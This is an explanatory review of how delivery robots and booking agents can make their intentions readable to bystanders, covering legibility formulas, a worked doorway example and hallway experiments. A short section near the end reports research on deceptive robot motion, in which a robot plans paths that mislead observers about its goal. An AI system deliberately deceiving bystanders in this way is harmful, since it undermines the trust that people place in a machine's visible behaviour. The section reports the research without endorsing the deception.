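# Making robots and software agents understandable to untrained bystanders

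## Who counts as a bystander, and what do they need to know?

A bystander is a person affected by a machine's behaviour who neither operates it nor asked for its service. Most research in human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots behave towards each other, concerns users, who own a robot, work with one or have asked one for a service. Bystanders have become more common as companies put delivery robots and driverless cars on public streets. Software can now have bystanders too, because AI systems have begun to send messages to other people and make bookings for their users.

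A woman walking to work sees a delivery robot coming toward her. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2023) describes the model that Starship Technologies runs in Britain, Estonia and the United States: a knee-high, six-wheeled box weighing about 35 kilograms, with a blinking orange flag, white lights in front and red indicators behind. A customer nearby has ordered coffee through a phone app, which notifies them when the robot has arrived and unlocks the lid. The pedestrian doesn't have the app, so she has only the robot itself to help her decide, in a second or two, whether to step aside and to which side.

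A software agent might message a clinic's receptionist to ask for a Thursday appointment for a named patient. Such an agent is an AI system that takes actions through computers on someone's behalf. The receptionist would have to decide whether to answer it as she would answer the patient, and whether its "yes" to a time slot binds anyone. This example is invented, but executives are already deciding whether front-desk staff will face such requests. In *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*, Hughes (2026) reported in October 2026 that the booking company Zocdoc had opened its service to these agents. Its chief executive called this a "contrarian move" in a wary industry. In *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, Bruce (2026) reported that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, argued two weeks later that health systems must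 either block patients' agents or build their own.

### Operators, users, bystanders and principals

An operator controls or supervises a machine, like the remote staff at Starship who can take over when a robot gets into difficulty. A user is someone who has asked for the service, like the customer with the app. A principal is the person or organisation for whom a software agent acts. In the clinic, the patient is both user and principal, but these roles can easily belong to different parties. When an employee sets up an agent to chase invoices, the employee is the user and the company is the principal.

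Physical robots also act on behalf of people. Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Behind the Robot*, treat service robots as proxies for human beings and point out that someone who puts a robot last may be putting a person last. A pedestrian who makes a delivery robot wait also delays someone's lunch, but she may not think of it that way because she can't see the customer.

The receptionist is a bystander even though she reads, answers and books, because she did not ask for the agent and cannot steer it. The definition depends on a person's relation to the service, not their distance from the machine. The same person can also have different roles in different encounters. The coffee customer, for example, becomes a bystander on meeting somebody else's robot.

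### Why robotics came to bystanders late

In *Human-Robot Interaction* (2003), Scholtz and Bahrami set out five roles for people around robots: supervisor, operator, mechanic, teammate and bystander. Their bystander has no training but must share a space with the robot for a while, and so has to form some idea of how it behaves. One of their examples was a driver who needs to merge in front of a driverless car. They noted that the usual measures of a good interface, effectiveness and efficiency, don't suit bystanders, because they measure how well and how fast someone completes a task, and a bystander has no task to do with the robot. They proposed measuring how well a person's idea of the robot's behavior matches what it actually does.

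Researchers tried the method on 20 undergraduates with Aibo, Sony's robot dog, which responded to voice, buttons and the sight of a pink ball. Before touching the dog, only two students named all three, and three students named none. Each student then played for ten minutes with one of four versions of the dog, which varied in how dog-like and how consistent they were. When the dog's responses were partly random, students hesitated to call them random, and several blamed themselves for failing to work out its behavior. That last observation is the most interesting for bystanders, but it comes from a trial of the method with five people per version. The students also weren't bystanders, because they were science students who had agreed to take part, and the researchers told them how to interact with the dog before they played with it.

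Scholtz (2003), in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, observed that robotics experts had developed most ways of interacting with robots for other robotics experts. Studies of ordinary people mostly took place in laboratories, where participants are almost by definition not bystanders, because they have agreed to come, have heard instructions and know that the study is about the robot.

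Commercial deployment let researchers observe people whom nobody had recruited. Dobrosovestnova (2025), in *Inconsequential Encounters*, a doctoral thesis on Starship robots in Tallinn, dates this change to 2018, when the company launched its service in the English town of Milton Keynes. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Sirkin and colleagues (2020) organised a workshop, *The Forgotten in HRI*, for the field's main conference. They used the term "incidentally copresent persons", or InCoPs, for people who do not seek out a robot but find themselves in its presence. In the call for papers, available as ISPR's *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020), the organisers attributed the neglect of InCoPs to the field's reliance on laboratory studies. They asked what InCoPs do when they meet a robot, how designing for them differs from designing for users, and how to study them in the real world. Their topics ranged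 from negotiating the right of way to robot bullying and attempted theft.

*SIERA24*, a follow-up workshop at IEEE RO-MAN 2024, stated that the field had no accepted term for this group before 2020. That is compatible with Scholtz's bystander, which had existed for 17 years without becoming a subject of its own. *SIERA24* still described incidental encounters as poorly understood and often not designed for, and it invited papers on encounters with autonomous systems other than robots.

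In *Beyond the User*, Dobrosovestnova, Babel and Pelikan (2025) used field studies of service robots to map the positions people take towards a public robot. They sorted these positions into three settings, which they call ecologies: service, street life and public discourse. The thesis applies this scheme in detail to Starship robots. The service setting includes customers, vendors and maintenance staff. On the street, the thesis distinguishes people by how they travel, whom they are walking with, social category (a child, an older person) and job, since a window cleaner meets the robot differently from a commuter. It also includes people who choose to help, bully or explore the robot. Public discourse includes journalists, regulators and citizens with an opinion, some of whom have never encountered a robot.

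Dobrosovestnova objects to both "bystander" and "InCoP" because they make people sound more passive than they are. This seems right for street life, where people step aside, press crossing buttons for robots and dig them out of snow. The broad word is still useful for grouping people by what they lack. A cyclist, a window cleaner and a helper have little in common except that none of them has the app. The finer positions matter when someone has to decide what to communicate. A driver needs to know earlier than a pedestrian what the robot will do, and a would-be helper needs to know whether touching it is allowed. The mapping doesn't show how common each position is, because it is a conceptual scheme built from field observations and contains no counts.

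### No training, no consent, no means of inspection

Bystanders have no training, gave no consent and cannot inspect the machine. Each of these rules out a remedy that designers of ordinary products rely on.

Bystanders get no manual, tutorial or practice run, so a designer cannot assume they know what a blue light means. In Tallinn, Dobrosovestnova found people who were willing to help a stuck robot but held back because they did not know how to help or whether they were allowed to. Local news stories about other people helping reassured them.

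Bystanders have not consented to encountering a robot, and they cannot avoid it by declining to use it. A dissatisfied customer can delete an app or go to a competitor, and the company notices, but a pedestrian who dislikes delivery robots can only change her route. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites earlier research in which robots changed how non-users behaved even in incidental encounters. At a September 2025 workshop in Boston, participants from government, industry, healthcare and standards bodies concluded that most existing rules treat robots as products, vehicles or pilot projects. According to MassRobotics' *Public-Facing Robots in Shared Spaces*, those categories fail to account for machines that operate among "non-consenting members of the public".

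Researchers who put robots on streets can inform the public as a partial substitute for consent. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) lists this as a task both during and after a deployment. It is worth doing, but a person who reads a notice has not agreed to anything. At the clinic, a manager may consent by signing up to a platform that admits agents, and the receptionist then has to deal with them whether she likes it or not.

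Bystanders cannot inspect settings, status screens or logs, or ask "why did you do that?", so they guess, and their guesses err in opposite directions. Several passers-by whom Dobrosovestnova interviewed did not know that remote operators existed, while some online commentators thought that humans drove the robots the whole time. The receptionist is slightly better off because she can question the agent. But the answers come from the system she is trying to check, and she cannot see what the patient told it to do. She could phone the patient, but that would use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

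Bystanders vary in how familiar they are with a machine. Someone who passes the same robot every morning learns how it usually behaves, and a receptionist learns to recognise the software agents that often write to her. People find a machine hardest to understand when they first encounter it, and a machine that works in public meets new people every day.

### What a bystander may need to know

A bystander may need up to five pieces of information. They take different forms in the two encounters.

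| What to know | Pedestrian and delivery robot | Receptionist and booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| That a machine is acting | Plain from the box, though a remote operator may have taken over | Not plain: the message may read like a patient's own |
| What it has noticed | Whether it has detected her | Whether it has registered that the clinic closes at noon on Thursdays |
| What it will do next | Stop, or pass on the left or right | Take the slot, ask for another, or also book elsewhere |
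| What it is for | Carrying groceries, or patrolling and filming | Booking only, or also collecting prices and records |
| Who answers for it | Whom to call if it blocks a ramp | Who pays if nobody turns up |

The columns differ in what bystanders need to know first. On the pavement, they need to know the robot's next move within seconds, and who answers for it matters only if something goes wrong. At the desk, there is no risk of collision, but the receptionist may be about to discuss a patient's health with an agent. She needs to know early on that she is dealing with one, whom it acts for and what it may agree to.

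Very little of this resembles what engineers usually mean by explaining a machine. A transparency standard from the engineering body IEEE distinguishes most clearly between what different groups need. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, and the final text appeared in March 2022 as the *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues). The draft covers software such as chatbots as well as robots, and rates transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, for the public and bystanders, for safety certifiers, for accident investigators, and for lawyers and expert witnesses. A certifier may need test records and source code. An investigator wants a record of what the machine did before the accident and, ideally, how it decided. The user of a care robot should be able to ask what it would do if she fell, and build up an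 understanding from the answers over weeks.

A pedestrian does not have weeks to study a system, and source code would not help her. For bystanders, the levels start by requiring that people be unlikely to mistake the system for anything else and that it identify itself at the start of any interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it records. These requirements cover the first row of the table and part of the second. In the summary by Winfield and colleagues, no bystander level requires the machine to show what it will do next, which is the pedestrian's most urgent question, or for whom it acts, which is one of the receptionist's.

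### Terms for readable behaviour

A mental model is a person's picture of what a machine perceives, what its goal is and what it can do, used to guess its next action. When Starship robots were new in Tallinn, some drivers stopped to let one cross, as they would for a pedestrian, while the robot waited for the car to pass. These drivers had the wrong mental model of the robot.

Behaviour is legible when an observer can infer the machine's goal from it quickly and confidently. If a robot facing two doorways veers early and clearly towards the left one, a stranger can tell where it is going long before it arrives. Behaviour is predictable when it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Someone who knows that the robot is heading for the left doorway expects it to go straight there, so the early veer makes its movement more legible but less predictable. The formal definitions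 make this conflict exact. Bystanders usually do not know the goal, so legibility matters a lot to them. Scholtz and Bahrami used "predictability" more loosely, for how much of a robot's behaviour a person can foretell after some practice, so their results should not be read as measuring either property.

An implicit cue is information carried by the action itself, as when a car slows down well before a crossing. An explicit signal is information added only to communicate, such as a recorded "please go ahead" played over a loudspeaker. People on the street already use both. Pelikan and colleagues note that people use indicators and horns to show where they are going, and also adjust their movements to one another, for instance when overtaking.

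## How can movement show where a robot is going?

A robot's movement gives people a clue about where it is going, whether or not anyone designed it to, and a designer can make the clue clearer by changing the robot's path. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, worked out how a robot could calculate such a path for itself, and much of the later research builds on their formulas or proposes alternatives. They had in mind a person clearing a table with a robot, who must see which of two objects it is reaching for in order to take the other. A pedestrian has a similar problem when she is trying to tell which side a delivery robot will pass her on.

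### Two inferences in opposite directions

If you know that a colleague wants coffee, you can expect him to pour beans into the grinder. Psychologists call this goal-to-action inference. If you see him pouring the beans, you can guess that he wants coffee, which is action-to-goal inference. Dragan and colleagues based predictability on goal-to-action inference and legibility on action-to-goal inference.

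In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare predictable and legible motion to styles of handwriting. People write their diaries in whatever hand takes least effort, and write more carefully when someone else has to read it. A robot's movement can be both predictable and legible when only one goal could explain it. The two properties conflict when two objects stand close together, because a hand that reaches straight for one also travels most of the way towards the other.

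To calculate either inference, the robot needs an observer model, a built-in assumption about how a person watching draws conclusions. Dragan and colleagues based theirs on the principle of rational action, which holds that people expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently. Psychologists developed the principle partly from studies of infants, who show surprise when an action makes no sense for its apparent goal. They later found that it also applies to robots.

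A cost function, C, puts a number on efficiency. It assigns every path a cost, and a low cost means that the observer would regard the path as efficient. If people expect robots to take short paths, C can simply be the path's length. The most predictable path to a goal is then the one with the lowest cost. An observer would not be astonished by a path that is slightly longer, so the model allows for other paths but makes them exponentially less likely as their cost rises:

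predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

Here exp(−C) means 1 divided by e (about 2.72) raised to the power C, so each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely.

To get from a movement to a goal, the model uses Bayes' rule:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

The left side is the probability that the robot is heading for goal G, given what the observer has seen. P(G) is the probability she gave that goal before the robot moved, which is the same for every goal if she had no reason to favour one. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the robot works out the right side for each candidate goal and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The remaining term comes from the cost function:

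P(path so far | G) ∝ exp(−[cost so far + lowest remaining cost to G]) ÷ exp(−[lowest cost from start to G])

This compares the most efficient path to G that begins with the movement seen so far against the most efficient path to G overall. If the robot has already strayed far from an efficient path to G, G is probably not its goal. Strictly, the calculation should cover every path the robot could still take, but Dragan and Srinivasa use only the most efficient one. This approximation works well for simple cost functions and is fast enough for a robot to compute as it moves.

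The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the robot's real goal, R, over the whole movement, with more weight on the early moments:

legibility(path) = ∫ P(R | path up to time t) · f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt, where f(t) = T − t

T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls steadily from T at the start to zero on arrival, when the robot's destination is obvious. Robot planners still use this kind of weighting, as in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a study of robots meeting distracted and undistracted people in hallways.

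### A worked example

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and is heading for a doorway on the right at (1, 4), with another doorway on the left at (−1, 4), all in metres. The formula scores paths by length, and a multiplier of 5 sets how strongly the observer counts a detour as evidence against a goal. Both doorways are equally far from the start, so most of the formula cancels out, and the probability the observer assigns to each doorway is proportional to exp(−5 × remaining distance to it).

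If the robot drives straight to the right-hand doorway, it passes through (0.25, 1), which is 3.09 metres from that doorway and 3.25 from the left-hand one. At that point, the probability that it is heading for the right-hand doorway is about 0.69. If it first drives diagonally to (1, 1), it is 3.00 metres from the right-hand doorway and 3.61 from the left-hand one, and the probability rises to about 0.95. This detour lengthens the whole trip by 7%, from 4.12 to 4.41 metres.

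| Distance forward | Straight path: probability of right doorway | Path through (1, 1): probability of right doorway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 m | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 2 m | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 3 m | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 4 m | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Almost all of the detour's benefit comes in the first half of the trip. If the robot passes these five points at equal intervals, and the points are weighted 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the straight path has a legibility score of about 0.69 and the detour 0.78.

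The multiplier of 5 is arbitrary, and the result depends on it. With a multiplier of 1, the probabilities one metre forward would be 0.54 and 0.65. The detour would still be better, but an observer who thinks robots wander anyway wouldn't learn much from it. In the published formulas this number is part of C, so a designer who wants real probabilities has to find out from people how strongly detours affect their guesses about where a robot is going.

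The result depends even more on which goals the observer has in mind. If there is a third doorway at (3, 4), further to the right, the full formula gives it a probability of about 0.79 after the detour through (1, 1), and the probability of the robot's real goal falls to 0.20. The straight path would have given the real goal 0.49. An exaggerated movement that is clear to someone who knows of two doorways therefore misleads someone who has noticed three. Dragan and Srinivasa similarly point out that when three goals are in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because leaning either way suggests a neighbouring goal.

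In a laboratory, the researcher chooses the candidate goals and shows them to everyone, but a robot among pedestrians doesn't know which goals they are considering. Some planners avoid this problem by narrowing what the robot has to show. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes one extension of the formulas that replaces fixed destinations with moving regions, so that a robot can show whether it will pass an oncoming person on the left or the right. This is much closer to what a pedestrian needs to know, and there are only two possibilities.

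### The first experiment

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa tested whether legibility and predictability actually conflict when people watch a movement. They recruited 432 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person watched slowed-down videos of one of three characters: a dot on a screen, a human actor, or HERB, a two-armed mobile robot. The character reached for one of two objects close together, either directly or on a path that bent away from the other object. The researchers cropped out the actor's head so his gaze would not reveal which object he was reaching for.

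Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Wrong guesses scored 0, and right guesses scored more the earlier they came. The average score was 6.75 for the legible path and 5.73 for the predictable one, while guessing at random moments would have scored 2.5. Other participants drew the path they expected towards a known goal, then watched the videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched that path. The predictable path scored 0.8 points higher than the legible one.

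Both differences were statistically significant, which supports the claim that a movement can gain in one property while losing in the other. But the effects were small, with the type of path accounting for about 2% of the variation in each measure (an eta squared of .02).

The results for the separate characters are weaker than the overall result. The 2014 paper reports that people found the human actor's direct path more predictable, but it gives an adjusted p-value of 0.28, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The same figure appears in Dragan's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, though it may be a misprint for 0.028. With the value as printed, the predictability result is statistically significant only for the dot.

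Like laboratory participants, these online recruits were not bystanders. They could see both candidate goals, had nothing else to do, and had no reason to get out of the way.

### HERB and the shared cost function

The predictability result did not hold for HERB. The robot calculated that the direct path was clearly more predictable than the bent one, at 0.54 against 0.42, but people rated the bent path as at least as close to what they had expected. Their drawings show why. They mostly drew straight lines for the dot and the human actor, but for HERB some drew straight lines and others drew curves much like the legible path.

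The researchers then asked five local people with no technical background how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One person thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless it came from the right. Another also expected it to come from the right, because a robot would be more careful than a human. A third thought HERB was too stiff to reach smoothly and expected two straight segments, with one joint moving at a time. The fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth thought it would push against the other object for support.

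The formulas use a single C, which assumes that everyone watching HERB agrees on what counts as efficient for it. Five interviews can't show how common each expectation is, but they do show that this assumption can fail even for a simple reach across a table. The people interviewed disagreed mostly about how big HERB's hand is, how its joints work, and how careful it is. People agree about dots because a dot has no body to form theories about. A delivery robot does have a body, and few pedestrians know how tightly it can turn.

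Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a robot could learn C from an observer who demonstrates how she expects it to move, or that the observer could get used to how the robot moves. Either could work with a colleague. A passer-by will not demonstrate anything and may be gone in a few seconds, so the robot has to rely on one guess about what strangers in general expect.

However, the legibility result did hold for HERB. People identified its goal sooner from the bent path, and the advantage was about as clear as for the dot and clearer than for the human actor. This is odd if the formula needs the right C to work, but people may need much less than the formula does. Anyone who believes that a hand moving away from an object won't grasp it will choose the other object, whatever path they would have drawn beforehand. That would be good news for bystanders, but the evidence comes from only one pair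 of paths and a choice between two objects.

### How much exaggeration is too much?

In the doorway example, the robot could drive even further to the right. Going through (3, 1) would raise the probability of the right doorway from 0.95 to 0.999, on a path 6.77 metres long, which is 64% longer than necessary. Going through (10, 1) would raise the probability slightly more, and the legibility score sets no limit on how far the robot can detour.

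In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) describe a program that finds legible paths automatically. It starts with the most predictable path and makes many small changes, each of which raises the legibility score. The paths soon bent away from the wrong goal, an exaggeration that animators use deliberately but that nobody had programmed in. The bending continued as the program ran, and the researchers proved that, with two goals and their usual cost function, every step pushes the path further from the wrong goal and the cost can rise without limit.

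The model's observer must always divide her belief among the listed goals, so even when a robot swings absurdly far to the right, she still thinks it is more likely to be heading for the right doorway than the left one. A real person would start to wonder whether the robot was broken or going somewhere else.

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the path's cost at β, so that C(path) ≤ β. They call the paths within this cap a trust region, because the observer model can be trusted only there. In the doorway example, a cap of 4.5 metres would allow the detour through (1, 1) but not the one through (3, 1).

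A later experiment tested seven levels of the cap on exaggeration. The lowest allowed none, and the others doubled from 10 to 320. Of 320 people recruited online, 297 gave usable answers. Each watched one slow, 28-second video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped it when confident which goal the dot was heading for. The cap had a much larger effect than the choice of path had in the first experiment, with an eta squared of .2. All paths with a cap of 20 or more were significantly more legible than the predictable path, and the average score peaked at a cap of 40.

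The researchers had expected scores to fall after the peak, but the scores did not fall significantly. The answers suggested that the score could miss confusion partway along the most exaggerated path, because people either guessed almost at once or waited until the dot arrived. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path with a cap of 0, 40 or 320, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Accuracy and confidence were both highest at 40. At 320, people were much more likely to believe the dot was heading for neither goal.

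Both papers print a p-value of 0.45 for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320, which would mean no reliable difference. This must be an error, because the test statistic printed beside it (t = 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.02. The evidence that too much exaggeration confuses people is therefore stronger than the printed p-value would indicate, though it comes from people watching a moving dot.

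The dot was also a favourable case because the cap limits cost as measured by C, and people's drawings had already shown that C was about right for dots. Nobody knows the right C for HERB, so a cap may not keep the robot's motion within what people find normal. Dragan and Srinivasa list the choice of β for a given situation as an open problem, and note that the robot has to exaggerate more when the goals are close together.

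People expect a robot to keep clear of obstacles, so Dragan and Srinivasa added a penalty for getting close to them to the cost function. When moving closer to an obstacle helped to distinguish the goals, the program still moved the path closer than people would expect. This problem matters more on a pavement than on a table. A delivery robot planned this way might drive nearer to a lamp post, or to a person it treats as an obstacle, to show someone else where it was going.

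### Where the observer stands

These calculations all assume that the observer can see the robot's exact position no matter where she is. But someone standing beside a robot may hardly notice a bend to the right that is obvious to someone sitting opposite it. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (2016), corrected for this by projecting the path and the goals onto a flat image of what the observer sees and calculating cost within that image. The planner then exaggerated movements in different ways. For example, the further of two bottles appears higher in the image when seen from the side, so a hand reaching for it rises instead of swinging outwards.

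They also modelled an observer whose view is sometimes blocked. While the robot is out of sight, the observer estimates its probable position from where it disappeared and how long ago. Exaggerating the path behind an obstacle wastes effort, so the planner bends the path where people can see it and otherwise keeps it nearly straight.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested both ideas with online recruits. In a test with 94 usable responses, people found a dot's path more legible when it passed through a gap in the obstacle where they could see it. In a second test, with 196 usable responses, people watching a dot from the side found the path planned for that view more legible, though the difference only just reached significance (p = .04). When the dot came down towards its goal, several people thought it was changing its mind. They had taken its rise to mean that it was heading for the further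 object, so its descent seemed to mean the nearer one.

The largest study used a simulated robot arm and collected 278 responses. People guessed the arm's goal correctly 20% of the time when its path was planned for an all-seeing observer, and 44% of the time when the planner took their viewpoint into account. In the tests with dots, people chose between two goals. If they did so here too, both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, and the path planned for an all-seeing observer would have actively misled people. The paper concludes that the arm's movement alone may not be enough from some viewpoints, and proposes moving the robot's head and torso as well.

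People may see a robot in the street from the front, from behind or from across the road, so a path that is clear from one viewpoint may be unclear from another. *Through the Clutter* (2024) describes how Faria and co-workers tried to find a movement that was the best compromise for several people at once, and tested it with videos of a simulated robot. A compromise seems right for a robot in public, but each person gets a less clear signal than the robot could have given to that person alone.

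### Do other methods work better?

A robot that exaggerates its movements to show where it is going may not be copying what people do. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, filmed 14 people reaching for one of two bottles. In half of the trials, they asked participants to show an observer which bottle they wanted through movement alone. In those trials, people hardly exaggerated their paths, but they took longer (750 milliseconds on average, against 650) and opened their hands to the widest point earlier in the reach. Many also changed their grip, for instance by taking the further bottle from above. Two people in the pilot did exaggerate strongly, but they already knew the research.

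The researchers then gave these cues to a simulated robot arm and showed 30 people videos of all the combinations. The score was the share of the video that a person watched before guessing correctly, with a wrong guess counting as the whole video, so lower was better. The average was 0.53 without any cues, 0.63 with exaggeration alone, and 0.44 with all four cues together, which was the best result. Kebüde and colleagues suggest that exaggeration did worse because people had poor depth perception on a flat screen and saw only one direction of exaggeration. This fits the viewpoint results. It also means that a designer can't assume that adding a sideways bend to a robot's path will help.

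Most papers that propose a method for legible movement compare it with one other method, on a path that suits the new method. To compare methods more fairly, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, made a set of paths by hand, measured how often people guessed the goal from each, and checked whether ten scoring formulas from six papers agreed with the results. In the main test, 640 online recruits watched videos of a real robot arm reaching for one of three objects. Each person saw one of eight paths, first a quarter of it, then half, three quarters and all of it.

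The formulas agreed with people only moderately, with correlations of around 0.5. Several gave low scores to the clips that people understood best, because the formulas penalise long paths and people guess better when they have seen more of a path. The best match came from a method that uses people's guesses in its calculation, so it can hardly replace asking people. Among the purely mathematical methods, Wallkotter and colleagues recommend one by Bodden and co-workers, which measures how closely the hand's direction of travel lines up with the direction of the goal.

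Dragan's formula was about average in this test and did badly in a second one, where 102 people watched a simulated arm from one of three angles. It scored the straight path higher, but people found the other path easier to read. With only two paths, this test could show little more than whether a formula picked the better one. The researchers also used every formula with its published settings, without adjusting them to the task. The results don't settle which formula is best, but they are a good reason not to treat a high legibility score as proof that people will understand a robot.

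Researchers have moved from designing cost functions by hand to learning legible movement from data, according to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026). Some now use diffusion models, the kind of AI behind many image generators. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a planner that can produce movements ranging from ambiguous to very clear, whereas earlier planners produced only a single, maximally legible path. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier diffusion method for ignoring how ambiguous the scene was and for needing someone to set by hand how much to exaggerate the movement.

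These methods address how much to exaggerate a movement, which the trust region left open. Designers still need to know what people infer from movement, because a system that learns to raise a legibility score reproduces any flaws in that score. Testing has also often been limited. *Through the Clutter*, which tested legible movement on a real robot arm with people in the room, points out that researchers had evaluated several earlier methods only in simulations or videos, and some without any participants.

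### Movement that misleads

A robot that can calculate what an observer will believe can also use the calculation to mislead her. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive Robot Motion*, studied how people conceal the goal of a movement and built a mathematical model that lets a robot do the same, partly to make games against robots more engaging. In the doorway example, the robot could drive up the middle to (0, 3) before turning right. An observer would then give each doorway a probability of 0.50 for most of the trip, and the path would be 4.41 metres long, the same length as the legible detour. Or the robot could go through (−1, 1) first, which would make the observer about 95% sure of the wrong doorway, on a path 22% longer than the direct one. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* plans for several observers at once and includes movement that is deliberately hard to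 read. A bystander who sees only the beginning of a path can't tell whether it is deceptive, since a robot driving to (−1, 1) looks the same whether it is heading for the left doorway or pretending to. *Deceptive Robot Motion* also examined repeated deception, which matters because legible movement is useful only as long as people believe it.

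## Does readable movement help people who are walking or distracted?

In most experiments on legible movement, participants sit and watch a robot. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot in a corridor is moving too, and she needs to know on which side it will pass her. She can already tell that it is heading for the end she came from, but the side it takes may depend on what she does. If both move towards the same wall, one has to change course.

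People walking towards each other often work out between themselves which side to pass on. In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper describe how Amazon warehouse workers do it. One of the researchers spent a shift moving carts along walkways 1.2 to 1.8 metres wide, most of them hardly wider than a cart. Workers chose a side by looking at each other and at where poles and pallets left room. The side became clear about 3 metres before they met in heavy clutter, and up to 15 metres before in open spaces. Workers had very little preference for the right, so a robot that always kept right would have got in the way.

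Video studies are also a poor way to find out how much distance people want. In *No Need for Speed?*, Song, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of a delivery robot approaching at 1.6 to 11 km/h, filmed by a camera moving towards it. Viewers pressed a button when they would have started to adjust their path. On average, the robot was then 5.1 to 9.1 metres away, depending on its speed. People in the real corridor stood beside an open door and stepped through it when they felt uncomfortable. They let the robot come within 1.5 to 4.6 metres first. The tasks differed, and the number of participants is unclear (the abstract gives 11 and the methods section 26), but the gap is too large to justify copying distances from a video study into a robot. According to *Point of View* (2026), designers mostly tune robots' navigation while looking down on a simulated scene, so they often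 don't even have a pedestrian's view.

### Five ways to pass someone in a hallway

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis studied people who had to get past the robot themselves. They used room dividers to build a hallway in a laboratory, 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Forty-five people played factory inspectors, walking back and forth to put stickers on an easel at each end. They turned round when a gong sounded, so they met the robot head-on at each of the six crossings in a trial. The robot drove at up to 0.33 metres per second, less than a third of their walking speed.

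Each person completed five trials, and the robot used a different controller (the program that chooses its movements) in each one. Twenty times a second, every controller generated 250 possible paths covering the next three seconds and scored them on safety and progress. The controllers differed in what else they rewarded.

The destination controller rewarded paths that made clear which end of the hallway the robot was heading for. The ends lie in opposite directions, so driving straight down the middle already made this perfectly clear, and the robot did not need to move aside to communicate it. The fixed-side controller picked left or right at random in advance and steered visibly that way, whatever the person did. The adaptive-side controller predicted which side the person would take, assuming she kept her current speed and direction, and signalled the other side. Another controller had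 no legibility term and only avoided collisions.

The remaining controller, social momentum, treats the robot and the person as one rotating system. Two walkers who pass each other also turn about the point midway between them, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on the side. Their angular momentum measures how clearly they are turning, and it is zero if they are on course to collide. The controller rewards movements that strengthen whichever rotation has begun, so the robot follows the person's choice of side and then keeps to it. *Social Momentum*, an earlier paper by Mavrogiannis, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues, tested the method with 180 people who watched videos and 105 who walked near the robot in a crowded laboratory. The viewers could quickly tell how the robot would pass people. The walkers accelerated little, and their impressions of the robot were indistinguishable from impressions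 of one under remote human control. Mavrogiannis co-wrote both papers.

After each hallway trial, participants rated the robot's competence and how uncomfortable it made them, from 1 to 9. The researchers also used the recorded movements to calculate how close the participant and robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. The "gap settled" column below shows how long before they were closest this predicted gap rose above 0.8 metres and stayed there. The last column shows the robot's share of the work of avoiding a collision.

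| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Gap settled | Robot's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No legibility term | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

People found social momentum and the adaptive side significantly more competent than the other three controllers. The destination controller, which is the most similar to the original legibility formula, came last on every measure in the table. Participants complained that it "ignored my location" and reported more frustration and more mental and physical effort with it than with the two adaptive controllers.

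Acceleration, which rises when a person has to brake or swerve, showed a similar pattern. It was significantly lower around all three controllers that signalled a side than around the destination controller (p < .01) or the one without a legibility term (p < .05 or better). People's paths were no straighter, however.

One result doesn't fit the others: participants' ratings of the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go" did not differ significantly between controllers. The statement's wording may explain this, because everyone knew that the robot was going to the other end. Or people may not have found the better controllers any easier to read, in which case something else made those controllers better.

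Goyal and colleagues added the "gap settled" measure afterwards to avoid this problem, and they take an earlier time to mean that people understood sooner which side the robot would take. But the predicted gap also widens if the robot moves aside and the person takes no notice. Social momentum also has a built-in advantage on this measure. If both bodies are weighted equally, their angular momentum about the midpoint is half their relative speed times the predicted gap, so the controller rewarded almost the same quantity that the researchers later measured.

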